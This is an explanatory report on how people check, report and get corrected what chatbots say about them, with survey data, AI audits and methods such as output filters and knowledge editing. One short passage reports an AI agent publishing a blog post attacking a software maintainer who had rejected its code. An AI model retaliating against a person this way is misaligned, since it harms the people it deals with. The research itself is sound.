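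Getting people to check their records may be harder than getting them to complain. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, in a study for the same trade association, looked at people who had been refused credit in 1992. Only 8% asked to see their file, although the refusal might have been based on an error. About 2% of those refused disputed something, or roughly one in four of those who asked to see their file.

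### Medical notes

Many US patients can now read their doctors' notes online, a practice the OpenNotes project promotes. *Frequency and Types of Patient-Reported Errors in Electronic Health Record Ambulatory Care Notes* (Bell et al., 2020) reports a survey of patients at three US health systems about the notes they had read. Of the 136,815 people invited, 29,656 (22%) responded. Among the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year and answered the questions on errors, 4,830 (21%) said they had found a mistake. Of those, 2,043 (42%) called it serious, or about 9% of the 22,889.

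Among the mistakes that patients called very serious, those about diagnoses were the most common, followed by errors in their medical history. Patients can check their history much more reliably than their diagnoses. A woman knows better than anyone whether she has had her appendix out, so she will notice at once if her notes record someone else's operation as hers. But she may be wrongly sure that she doesn't have early kidney disease, or know only that nobody told her about it. Bell and colleagues did not compare the complaints with the medical records, so the 21% figure refers to mistakes that patients perceived.

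Doctors now also use AI tools that draft the note from a recording of the visit. The patient heard the same conversation, so she is a good judge of whether she mentioned chest pain, at least if she reads the note soon afterwards. If the clinic keeps the recording, people can use it to settle most disagreements about what somebody said, but not about whether the diagnosis was right. AI-drafted notes would then be a better test of subject checks than newspaper stories or ordinary medical notes.

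### Comparing the three

| | News stories | Credit files | Medical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| How subjects came to check | Researchers sent them the story | Researchers went through the files with them | They had already chosen to read their notes |
| Response rate | 68% | 3.9% | 22% |
| Errors found | 48% of stories (objective errors only) | 26% of people | 21% of readers |
| Who decided what was an error | The source | The agency, after asking the lender | The patient |

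The error rates in this table count different things, and a person with three credit files has three chances to find a mistake, so the rates are not a ranking of accuracy. Readers can, however, compare how much each result depends on the people who didn't reply.

Even if every story whose source didn't reply was free of factual errors, Maier's error rate would still be about 33%, down from 48%. The same extreme assumption would reduce the share of patients who found a mistake from 21% to 3.5% of everyone invited, although many of the non-respondents had probably never read a note. For credit files, it would leave 1% of the people invited, which is implausibly low, but the response rate alone can't rule it out.

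The FTC compared participants with people who hadn't replied. Their credit scores and payment histories were very similar, once staff had adjusted for the extra letters sent to people with low scores. But participants already had more than twice as many disputed accounts on file, an average of 0.15 against 0.065, so they were evidently more willing to complain than most people. The FTC expected any resulting bias to be modest, and pointed out that people who had disputed errors before might also have had fewer left to find.

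The credit study has the lowest response rate but the best procedure for deciding who was right, so it is better evidence than the newspaper surveys of how often an adjudicator will agree with subjects who object. The newspaper surveys are better evidence of how often subjects object, because a larger share of people responded.

### What carries over to AI statements

Subjects find many mistakes when someone shows them the text. This probably applies to AI statements too, since Rosa Marchetti would recognise the wrong owner's name on a screen as easily as in a newspaper. The surveys also suggest that a developer who waits for complaints will hear about only a small share of the errors subjects could have reported.

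The previous section's 1,000-claim example assumed that subjects report half of the harmful errors they see. If they reported 11% instead, and their other dispute rates fell in proportion, recall would drop from 32% to about 7%, while precision would stay at 62%. If they also saw only one claim in ten, recall would be below 1%. The 11% may be too low for serious errors, because it comes mostly from trivial ones. Marchetti would surely try harder to correct a false hygiene fine than a misspelt name. For an error that costs the subject money, the two-thirds in the 2011 credit study is perhaps a reasonable upper guess, but only if the developer provides the reminders and the help.

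The subjects of AI statements may report errors less often than newspaper sources do. In Maier's survey, 37% of the sources were government officials and 19% were business representatives. Many of them deal with the press as part of their job, but they still rarely complained. A private person who has never asked for a correction might be more upset by an error but less sure what to do about it. However, loyalty to a familiar reporter should not stop her from reporting a chatbot's error.

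The FTC's practice of keeping the original file is worth copying. Credit files change for many reasons, and without the saved copy the researchers could not have told which changes resulted from the disputes. A developer could save the answer that Marchetti complained about, along with the question that produced it. Because a chatbot's answers to the same question vary, the developer would need many answers from before and after the repair.

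The credit system's method of settling disputes is harder to apply to chatbots. Each entry in a credit file came from a lender, which the law requires to investigate. When a chatbot produces a claim from what it learned in training, there may be no supplier to ask, and the developer has to look for evidence itself. The developer could still follow the credit system's rule of deleting whatever can't be verified. This would work well for the false fine, but it would also let a restaurant remove a genuine fine from the chatbot's answers if the city had never put its inspection records online.

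## Audits: people, publishers and authors checking AI statements about themselves

Several research teams have shown people or organisations AI statements about themselves and asked what was wrong, as Charnley did with newspaper clippings. Exposure is close to 100% because the researchers show every participant the statements. These audits are therefore good evidence of what subjects can judge, but they don't reliably show what subjects would report unprompted.

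### What GPT-4o guessed about 303 people

*What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) describes a website called LMP2 (Language Model Privacy Probe), where visitors type in their name and see what a language model associates with it.

Suppose Rosa Marchetti wants to know whether a model can name her birthplace. She picks "place of birth" from a list of 50 features and enters the true answer, Bologna. The tool has up to five sentences that mean the same thing, such as "Rosa Marchetti was born in". It adds two letters to the end of each sentence and instructs the model to return the corrected last word. It tries each sentence with "Bo", the start of her true answer, and with 20 random pairs, such as "Li" or "am", so five sentences require 105 requests. If the model strongly associates her with Bologna, it should keep returning "Bologna" even when the letters don't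 match.

The tool then compares these answers with the ones the model gives about "this person", to discount guesses the model would make about anybody. It shows Marchetti the five leading guesses, ranked mainly by how often each appeared, and a confidence score, which is high when the answers converge on a single guess.

Staufer and Morehouse first tried the method on eight models with the names of 100 famous people and 100 people who don't exist. Confidence was generally higher for the famous people, as it should be. But the models were also confidently wrong, and many kept answering "ambidextrous" when asked which hand someone wrote with and "+1" when asked for someone's phone number. A developer therefore couldn't replace the subject's judgement with the confidence score.

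They then recruited 303 adults living in 19 EU countries through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, so the error rates say little about current models. Each participant chose three features, entered the true answers and judged the guesses. They said that the top guess was right 45% of the time. The results varied enormously by feature:

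| Feature | People who tested it | Top guess correct | Said the fact was online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% | 87% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% | 44% |
| Eye colour | 54 | 72% | 33% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% | 33% |
| Weight | 41 | 24% | 10% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% | 83% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% | 49% |
| Height | 47 | 0% | 19% |
| Medical condition | 9 | 0% | 33% |
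| Phone number | 4 | 0% | 50% |

The 45% depends heavily on which features people chose to test. Sex, sexual orientation, native language, eye colour and hair colour made up about a third of the 909 guesses and nearly two-thirds of the correct ones. Only about 26% of the other guesses were right. GPT-4o did particularly badly on facts a stranger might look up. Participants accepted 6 of its 65 guesses about their occupation, employer, field of work and place of work, although most of them said their occupation was online.

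A correct guess doesn't show that the model knew anything about the person. Eight participants tested how many people they had killed, and seven said the model's answer, presumably zero, was right. Names also reveal a lot. Guesses were right 50% of the time for people who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28% for people who thought it didn't. But the model may have learned some facts from the web, since guesses were right 61% of the time for facts that participants had seen or put online, and 32% for other facts.

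The method may make GPT-4o look better informed than it was. Staufer and Morehouse point out that GPT-4o did fairly well even on less common traits, such as blue eyes, which it wouldn't have done by always guessing brown. However, some requests for a blue-eyed participant ended in "bl", because the tool had taken those letters from the true answer. The random letter pairs always contain a vowel, so none could have started "blue", "brown" or "green". The comparison with "this person" should remove some of this advantage, but probably not all.

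For other features, the method biases the results against the model because it often cuts long or strictly formatted answers, such as dates, down to their first part. Some of the failures on dates of birth may therefore come from this truncation.

Nobody independently checked the participants' verdicts. The participants had little reason to lie about their eye colour, and entering the true answer first made it harder to judge the AI's answer generously afterwards. But the true answers stayed in their browsers, so the researchers couldn't check doubtful cases.

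### What people preferred not to check

In a separate survey, Staufer and Morehouse asked 155 EU residents how concerned they would be if a model knew or made up various facts about them. Phone numbers caused the most concern, at 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 4, followed by home addresses and medical conditions. Yet when the 303 participants could test any feature they liked, only four chose their phone number and nine their medical condition, each under 3%.

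In their March 2026 follow-up, Staufer and colleagues suggest that people avoid sensitive items when the list also offers harmless ones. Another likely reason is that participants had to type in the true answer. LMP2 doesn't keep that answer, but the company that runs the model necessarily receives the person's name and the first two characters of each answer. Someone worried that a chatbot associates her with an illness has to give the chatbot's developer a clue about her health to find out.

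This is a serious weakness of subject checks, because it means the most harmful private errors are among the least examined. It matters less for businesses, since Marchetti, for example, can ask a chatbot about her hygiene record without revealing anything the city doesn't already know.

At the end of the study, 72% of participants said they would want AI models to erase or correct personal data generated about them. The 11% of newspaper sources who had actually reported an error are probably a better guide to how many people would report errors. The survey question combined erasing with correcting, and many of the reasons people gave were about owning their data, which would apply equally to true statements. Participants also felt neutral about 68% of the guesses and considered only 4% a violation of privacy. Saying yes in a survey takes no effort, but most participants had questions about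 how a request would work, such as where to send it and what evidence it needed. Still, a few people who looked themselves up have gone as far as making legal complaints.

### Why a self-check is hard to interpret

Even a willing participant can have trouble deciding whether a guess is wrong. Staufer and colleagues list several reasons, including shared names. If a model describes Anna Kowalska as a dentist, an Anna Kowalska who teaches chemistry will reject the answer, but it may be true of another woman with that name. Adding "from Gdansk" to the question helps identify her but may also push the model towards stereotypes about people from Gdansk.

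Outdated facts are another difficulty. If an AI is asked where someone has worked and names a former employer, the answer isn't quite false. When the person complains, the developer needs to add a date, rather than delete the employer as they would if the AI had invented it.

Answers are also unstable, especially when the chatbot searches the web, because the same question can return different documents the next day. Staufer and colleagues therefore recommend that a self-check tool export a record of the exact questions, the model version, the time and the number of requests. Marchetti could attach this record to her complaint, and the developer could try to reproduce the error. LMP2 works only in English and the Latin alphabet, so it would be of little use to someone whose name usually appears in Greek or Bulgarian text.

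The study also doesn't show how often these guesses would appear in ordinary conversations. The researchers used GPT-4o through a programming interface, which has fewer safety filters than the ChatGPT website. A chatbot might decline to guess a private person's sexual orientation, or it might produce more guesses after a user supplied some background.

LMP2 grew out of two earlier tools. *ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) proposed that people test a model using what they know about themselves. For instance, someone could give the model her name and email address and see whether it supplies her phone number. The researchers tried this on a small model, OPT-1.3B, using details of thousands of people that they had extracted from its training data, so the people themselves did not judge the results.

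*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduced WikiMem, a collection of more than 5,000 test sentences covering 243 kinds of personal fact. Staufer tested 15 models on facts about 200 people and found that larger models had memorised more, and that models had memorised more about people with a larger web presence. The correct answers came from Wikidata, a public database that can be used to check claims about a senator but doesn't include Marchetti's birthplace. LMP2 fills this gap by having the person supply the correct answers.

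### Broadcasters grading answers based on their own reporting

When a chatbot tells someone what a news organisation reported, that organisation is the subject of the AI's statement. In December 2024 the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news and told them to use BBC sources where possible. BBC journalists with expertise in the topics then reviewed the answers, according to Press Gazette. Digital Content Next's *AI assistants error prone when it comes to news* (2025) reports that they found significant problems in 51% of the answers and at least some problem in 91%.

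The BBC then repeated the study on a larger scale with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. The results appear in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of the four chatbots, in 14 languages. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each broadcaster asked the chatbots to use that broadcaster's reporting where possible. 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

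They found that 45% of the answers had a significant problem, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader or seriously weaken the answer. The most common problem was sourcing. In 31% of answers, the chatbot cited sources that didn't support its claims, cited none, or made claims about its sources that nobody could verify. Significant inaccuracies appeared in 20% of answers, and 14% lacked important context. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, about twice the rate of any other chatbot, mainly because of its sourcing.

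Only some of these findings are subject checks. A Finnish journalist who marks down an answer about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar is an ordinary fact-checker, with no more first-hand knowledge than any well-informed person. She represents the subject when the answer claims to repeat what her broadcaster reported. Among answers that referred to the broadcaster's content, 15% seriously misrepresented it, and 6% added opinions that readers might have attributed to the broadcaster.

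Some of these errors were plain, and an adjudicator needs only the article to identify them. Perplexity attributed to Czech Radio the claim that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. In an answer about a Birmingham refuse collectors' strike, Perplexity altered one quotation from a BBC article and apparently invented two others.

Other objections were closer to matters of taste. The Dutch broadcaster NOS disliked ChatGPT's description of some climate measures as "positive", because readers might have thought NOS approved of them. Spain's RTVE objected that ChatGPT had described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience" when the source suggested he lacked "preparation". Both objections are reasonable, but a reader who wasn't concerned about a broadcaster's reputation might not have raised them.

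The broadcasters also had an interest in the result. In its report, the EBU asks for more control over how AI companies use news and urges regulators to consider acting. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites the 45% figure alongside the EBU's demand for enforceable accountability from AI companies. The study had some protection against exaggeration because journalists worked from written definitions and each broadcaster's project team checked that every significant problem had clear evidence. The central team then did another review.

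These checks would mainly have raised precision, not recall. The study also had no outside graders. It had no human-written answers for comparison either, which matters because newspaper sources have found factual errors in about half of the stories about them, and nobody knows how a journalist's summary would have scored under the EBU's rules.

The BBC's own results improved between the two rounds, from significant problems in 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. The trend is encouraging, and a difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain because the rounds differed. The broadcasters had to choose the second set of questions further in advance, so it probably contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are hard for chatbots. The BBC also used paid versions of some chatbots in the first round and free ones in the second.

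Journalists reported that grading a single answer could take several hours, particularly when its sources didn't help them verify it. Marchetti knows offhand who owns her restaurant, but someone checking a claim about a broadcaster's reporting has to find the right article in its archive. Publishers may therefore check answers accurately but need a lot of time to do it.

Many broadcasters normally try to block AI companies from reading their websites, but they lifted those blocks for the test. This and the request to use their reporting gave them far more answers about themselves to examine than they would normally see. The 15% may therefore not hold for ordinary answers, in which a chatbot might rely on somebody else's account of what the BBC reported.

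When the study came out, the EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still relying on the 2025 figures. More recent audits point to a different kind of failure. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but failed on context and judgement, in ways that could make conspiracy theories seem legitimate. Subjects will find these failures harder to report than a false quotation, because they can't point to a false sentence.

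### Authors checking how others describe their work

Authors were finding errors in descriptions of their work long before chatbots existed. In *Verification of Citations* (2008), Malcolm Wright and J. Scott Armstrong examined how researchers had used a well-known 1977 paper, co-written by Armstrong, on how to estimate the bias that arises when some people don't answer a postal survey. Of 50 studies that cited the 1977 paper, 49 reported its findings improperly.

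Armstrong was judging how others treated his own work, and he presumably wanted people to follow his advice. But the 1977 paper gave specific instructions, so anyone can check whether the later studies followed them. The result comes from a single paper, which Wright and Armstrong chose partly because misuse of it was easy to identify, so it can't show how common such errors are in general.

They recommended that researchers who rely on an important finding try to contact its authors to confirm that they have understood it. This would be a subject check before publication. Its advantage over complaints is that the author sees the statement before it can mislead anyone else, and doesn't have to discover it herself.

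A chatbot can't wait several days for an email reply before answering a question, but its developer could use email to check statements the chatbot makes repeatedly. If thousands of people ask what a famous psychology experiment found, the developer could send the chatbot's standard answer to the surviving authors and ask them to mark any mistakes.

Many authors asked to check an AI's summary of their paper might not reply. Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak (2022) requested data from 1,792 papers whose authors had stated in print that they would share it on request. Of these authors, 254 (14%) answered and 122 (7%) supplied the data. The response to a summary could well be higher, because reading a paragraph about one's own paper takes much less time than preparing a dataset, and some researchers would enjoy correcting a chatbot. But the authors in this study had already promised to help, and those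 asked to check a summary would not have.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?*, had GPT-4 review papers by 308 researchers and asked the researchers what they thought of the reviews. About 57% found the feedback helpful or very helpful. This shows that authors will read what an AI system writes about their work when someone gives it to them. The 57% isn't an accuracy rate, because authors may find a comment useful even if it rests on a misreading, or find an accurate criticism useless or unwelcome.

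A better test would give authors several factual statements about their own papers, some altered to be false. Some of the false statements should exaggerate the findings and others should understate them. The researchers would know which statements were false, so they could measure precision and recall directly and see whether authors accept the exaggerations.

### Two catches outside a study

In two well-known cases, subjects caught errors that had already reached the public. In May 2025, the US government's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) commission published a report on children's health. It cited Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist at Columbia University, as the lead author of a paper on anxiety in adolescents. When reporters from the news site NOTUS asked her about the paper, she said she hadn't written it.

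NOTUS found at least seven cited papers that did not appear to exist. The White House blamed formatting problems, and the government issued a corrected version. Some web addresses in the original reference list contained a marker left by OpenAI's software, which suggests that somebody used a chatbot to help compile it.

Keyes could settle the question immediately, but only once the reporters asked her. Authors rarely read every document that cites them, and a citation to a paper that doesn't exist may not show up in the databases that track citations to their real work.

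The second case began in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the plotting software Matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent published a blog post attacking him. The technology site Ars Technica covered the dispute, and Shambaugh found that its article attributed quotations to him that he had never said or written. Ars Technica withdrew the article, and its editor apologised and acknowledged that an AI tool had generated the quotations.

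Shambaugh had good reason to read the article closely because it was about a dispute he was involved in. He also had a public place to object, and the editors could compare the quotations with what he had written.

Both errors appeared on public pages. If a chatbot had mentioned the nonexistent Keyes paper to a student in a private conversation, neither NOTUS nor Keyes would have known, and the student might have cited it.

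### Errors that nobody checked

The 303 people who used LMP2 could have tested 50 features each, or 15,150 in total. They tested 909, which is 6%. Researchers can't extrapolate from these to the errors in the other 94%, because people chose the features themselves and avoided the sensitive ones. A future study could pick the features at random, let participants skip any they disliked, and record what they skipped. The researchers would then at least know which kinds of statement their error rate left out.

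The EBU's 30 questions aren't a random sample either. The broadcasters started from things people search for, then favoured questions on topics most of them had covered. That suited a study of how chatbots use their reporting, but it excluded local stories that only one outlet had covered, where a chatbot has fewer sources and people are less likely to notice a mistake. Some broadcasters added their own local questions, but the headline figures don't include them.

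Even among the 2,709 answers, the study can't show how many errors the journalists overlooked. A second group could independently regrade a random sample, and comparing the two sets of marks would give a rough, probably low, estimate.

There isn't even a list of cases like those of Keyes and Shambaugh from which to draw a sample. The error about Keyes became known because reporters checked a prominent government report, and the error about Shambaugh because he read an article about himself. Nobody has counted the researchers credited with nonexistent papers in documents that no reporter has checked.

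## Experiments: turning reports and user feedback into changes in a model

If the chatbot's developer checks the city's records and accepts that nobody ever fined the Blue Heron, it has to stop the chatbot from repeating the claim. The developer can block the answer after the model has written it (an *output filter*), correct the documents the chatbot looks up (*retrieval*), change the numbers inside the model that produce the claim (*knowledge editing*), or train the model on users' ratings (*preference training*).

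A lasting repair has to work when someone words the question differently, asks it in Italian, or asks about something that depends on the corrected fact. It also has to carry over to the next version of the model.

| Route | Rephrased questions | Other languages | Linked facts | Later model versions | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Works if the blocked words appear | Misses other spellings and scripts | Misses them unless they contain the blocked words | Lasts as long as the developer keeps it | Days |
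| Retrieval | Works if the search finds the right page | Usually works | Works if the model combines the facts correctly | Lasts as long as the page does | As soon as the service rereads the page |
| Knowledge editing | Works in part | Weak in distant languages | Mostly misses them | Fades with further training | Quick to make, slower to test |
| Preference training | Works in part | Little evidence | Little evidence | Depends on the developer reusing the ratings | Weeks or months |

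### Output filters: the names ChatGPT wouldn't produce

In late November 2024, people noticed that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024) describes how the chatbot stopped partway through its answer, deleted it and showed an error message. Users soon found other names with the same effect. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

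Some of these people had complained about ChatGPT. It had falsely claimed that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he was a whistleblower. He threatened to sue, and OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements within his 28-day deadline. Turley, a law professor, had written about a sexual harassment accusation that ChatGPT invented. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had described how to get ChatGPT's data about him deleted, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* inferred that OpenAI had responded by blocking his name.

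OpenAI didn't explain the list, so the link with complaints is partly guesswork. Zittrain, a Harvard professor, said he had never asked for his name to be blocked. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued OpenAI, but his name wasn't blocked.

A filter is quick to install and works whenever the name comes up, however the user words the question, but it doesn't change the model. The blocked names caused no errors in OpenAI's programming interface, which other companies use to build products on the same models, so the false claims could presumably still have reached those companies' customers. Staufer contrasts this with a search engine, which can remove a page about someone by deleting an entry from its index, whereas a language model has no such entry to delete.

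A name filter also blocks everything true about the person. Turley told The New York Times (*Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*) that it was chilling for academics to be falsely accused and then "effectively erased by the program after the error was raised". He told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him. For Rosa Marchetti, a block on "Blue Heron" could be worse than the false fine, because the chatbot would no longer recommend her restaurant. She wants a correct answer, which a filter can't supply. OpenAI has said in a data protection case that it could block a false birth date but not correct it.

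Blocking a name also affects other people who have it. Ars Technica pointed out that hundreds or thousands of people may be called David Mayer, and that a teacher with a pupil of that name couldn't have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. OpenAI lifted the block within about a week of the first reports and said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the Journal that systems need a way to distinguish people who share a name.

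A terrorism watch list had already caused similar problems for one David Mayer, a theatre professor in Manchester. A Chechen rebel on the list, now dead, had used Mayer's name as an alias, and Mayer's family told the Times that this had disrupted his travel, payments and correspondence until he died in 2023. OpenAI would not say whether Mayer's case was related to the block.

The developer could try a narrower filter that blocks only sentences containing both "Blue Heron" and "fined". This would miss a sentence saying the city had "penalised" the restaurant, and it would also block a true report about a different Blue Heron in another city.

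### Retrieval: correcting the documents

If the false claim comes from a document, the obvious repair is to correct the document. Marchetti can put a statement on her own website in minutes, and the chatbot's answer can change as soon as the service reads the page again. The correction doesn't depend on how the question is worded, provided the search still finds the page. A model that reads both English and Italian can use an English page to answer in Italian. The correction also remains in place if the model is replaced, because it is outside the model.

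However, the chatbot may answer without searching, and then it can repeat the old claim from memory. The false page may also belong to somebody who won't change it. Even if Marchetti's page appears in the search results, pages that contradict it may appear too, including pages that people publish to mislead chatbots.

In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions for which every search returned a correct document, an outdated one and a misleading one. The model answered 59% of the questions correctly. The test was deliberately harsh, but it shows that a correct page in the results doesn't guarantee a correct answer, a problem Chanel Bush also had with her bookshop's official Google listing.

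A developer could make a correct answer more likely by keeping its own file of confirmed corrections and giving the model the relevant one along with the question. It could mark these corrections as more reliable than ordinary web pages. It could also withdraw a mistaken correction from the file more easily than it could undo a change to the model itself.

### Knowledge editing: how to change one fact

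Knowledge editing is for claims that come from the model's own memory. One of the best-known methods, ROME, treats a table of numbers inside the model, W, as a directory. When the model reads "the owner of the Blue Heron", it converts the restaurant's name into a list of numbers, the key k. Multiplying W by k gives another list, the value, which makes the model more likely to answer "Daniel Price".

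The editor first finds a value v that would steer the answer towards "Rosa Marchetti". It then calculates the difference between v and the current value, r = v − Wk, and adds a small correction to W. This correction changes the output for k by exactly r while changing the output for keys common in ordinary text as little as possible.

A different question produces a slightly different key, k₂, and receives only part of the correction. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, show that the new question's output changes by αr, where

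α = (kᵀC⁻¹k₂) ÷ (kᵀC⁻¹k)

and C summarises the keys found in ordinary text. If the two keys are identical, α is 1 and the whole correction gets through. If the model represents the two questions very differently, α is close to 0 and the old answer remains.

### How often a single edit works

Early tests of these methods reported success rates of around 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that the methods corrected only 38.5% of a model's wrong answers under realistic conditions. They tested the methods on ordinary quiz questions, including some about people, such as whom Grete Stern married.

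The older tests had been too easy in several ways. They gave the model the correct words as it went along, so one wrong word couldn't lead to another. They also checked the answer only up to the length of the correct one. Asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model answered "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". A test that stopped after "April 1st" would have marked this as correct.

The 38.5% is an average over six methods, some of which hardly worked at all. These are the results for five of them on Llama-3-8b, a small open model from 2024:

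| Method | Edited question | Rephrased question | Edited questions after 1,000 edits | Unrelated facts after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 69% | 57% | 0.1% | 0% |
| MEMIT | 65% | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| FT-M | 56% | 58% | 23% | 0.4% |
| WISE | 12% | 14% | 7% | 10% |
| GRACE | 2% | 10% | 2% | 100% |

With a single edit, the best methods corrected about two-thirds of the errors, and most of those corrections also worked on rephrased questions. That might be enough for a developer with one important error to fix. After 1,000 consecutive edits, the same methods left the model unusable. GRACE avoided this damage by storing edits in a separate add-on, but its edits rarely worked.

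MEMIT can also make many edits at once, which worked better than making them one at a time, but no method that Yang and colleagues tried in batches scored above 30% after 1,000 edits. In a smaller test of 100 edits in five batches, each new batch weakened the earlier ones. If a developer used MEMIT to process complaints as they arrived, an edit made for someone else's complaint a week later could therefore undo Marchetti's correction.

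### Linked facts and other languages

If the developer teaches the model that Marchetti owns the Blue Heron, the model should also answer correctly when asked which restaurant Marchetti owns. *SUIT* (2025) introduced a new editing method and compared it with two older ones, using 100 edits about well-known subjects. The models got only 19% to 26% of the logical consequences right. All three methods scored zero on questions that reach the edited subject through another fact, such as who owns the restaurant at a particular address. The models also gave correct answers in only 22% to 60% of cases about other facts on the same subject, which should have stayed the same, so correcting the owner's name could make the model's answers about the menu wrong.

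*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) helps explain these failures. A model answers a two-step question in stages, first identifying the owner and then looking for her birthplace. If the edit is in a late layer, the correct owner's name may appear too late for the second step. The paper's remedy, Redundant Editing, raised accuracy on two-step questions from about 16% to about 32%, but it made the text less natural and affected more facts that should have stayed the same.

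A correction made in one language can have a much smaller α in another. Verma and colleagues edited facts in English in Llama-3.1-8B and measured how much of the correction reached other languages. For German, α was at most about 0.4, and for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08. Even if the whole correction had reached Hindi, it would often have failed, because the change the model needed in Hindi was largely different from the one it needed in English.

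With AlphaEdit, one of the stronger methods, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 97% of cases in English and 90% in German, but only 54% to 59% in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. This is a lenient test, since a model can pass it and still write something other than the new answer. A developer could edit the fact separately in each language, but that would multiply the edits and therefore the damage.

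### Edits and later versions

Developers often train a model further after releasing it, to improve its reasoning or adapt it to a particular job. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method and later training. The later training usually weakened the edits, even though its material was unrelated to the edited facts. In the worst case with one common training technique, the share of successful edits fell from 93% to 50%, while some combinations lost almost nothing.

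*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts are less durable than facts learned in the original training. It suggests this is because a model originally learns a fact from many differently worded texts and stores it in many places, while an editing method usually writes it in one place from one sentence.

A new model trained from scratch won't contain the edit. The developer would have to keep a list of confirmed corrections and apply them again. The developer could also use the list to test each new version before release. For example, they could ask the model who owns the Blue Heron, in several wordings and languages, and hold back the release if it named Daniel Price again.

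### Damage that the usual tests miss

Anand also studied how 1,000 edits affect unedited facts. He gave the model passages that agreed or disagreed with the answer it had learned, and measured how strongly it favoured the passage's answer over its own. A good model should favour the passage's answer when the passage is trustworthy but not when it is false.

After 1,000 edits with the gentlest method, the model's score on a general knowledge test had not changed, but the model had become much worse at judging which passages to believe. Among the quarter of decisions in which it was most confident, the error rate rose from 22% to 34%. Random changes of a similar size did almost no harm, so the problem came from the editing and not just from disturbing the model. Accuracy at choosing between a correct, an outdated and a misleading document fell from 59% to 47%.

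Knowledge editing and retrieval can interfere with each other. Editing a thousand facts about some subjects may make the chatbot worse at using the correct web pages about others.

Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand tried did even worse, falling to random guessing on the general knowledge test. Tests of the edited facts still passed 100% of the time, so a developer that checked only whether each complainant's correction had worked would not notice the decline.

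These experiments used small open models, and companies can test changes to their own models far more thoroughly. Cheng and colleagues also found that edits held up better in larger models. But the results are a good reason not to edit a model every time a subject complains.

### Making a model forget a person

Some subjects want the model to stop making any claims about them. Researchers call making a model do this *unlearning*, and it is harder than changing one fact. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) uses the actor Jackie Chan as an example. An editor can remove individual facts about him, but the aim is to remove everything associated with him, however a question is worded, so the paper's method edits a selection of facts together.

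In *PRMU*, Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested methods for making a model forget a person, using 1,080 public figures and about 92,000 questions, some with photographs. As in a real request, the developer gets only the person's name and picture, not the original training documents. For each person, the test also includes five people similar in occupation, nationality, age, fame and appearance, to see whether the model forgets them too. They found that the more aggressively existing methods removed the target, the more they damaged what the model knew about similar people. Indirect questions about the person, or questions that included a photograph, could still bring the information back.

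Unlearning can also fail to carry over fully between languages. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested 174 languages and found that after a fact was unlearned in one language, fewer than 20% of the routes to it through other languages were blocked as fully. Someone who couldn't get the fact in English might therefore get it by asking in another language.

Chen and colleagues kept only facts that a model had already learned, which makes sense for measuring forgetting. But false claims about obscure people often have no stored fact behind them. If the developer suppressed "Daniel Price" without supplying the true owner, the model might produce another name. Marchetti would be better off if the model learned to answer "I don't know."

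### What happens to a thumbs-down

Most users who notice an error will see a thumbs-down button before they find a report form. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can affect ChatGPT. During training, the model writes answers, *reward signals* score them, and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring answers. The signals cover things like correctness, helpfulness and safety, and one can come from users' ratings. OpenAI also uses the ratings in A/B tests, where it gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's.

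Preference training can teach a model general habits, such as a friendlier tone or more willingness to admit ignorance, but it is poorly suited to correcting one fact. A thumbs-down doesn't show which sentence was wrong or how to correct it, whereas a report form can collect both, along with evidence and the reporter's identity. Preference training is also slow. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, roughly one every ten weeks.

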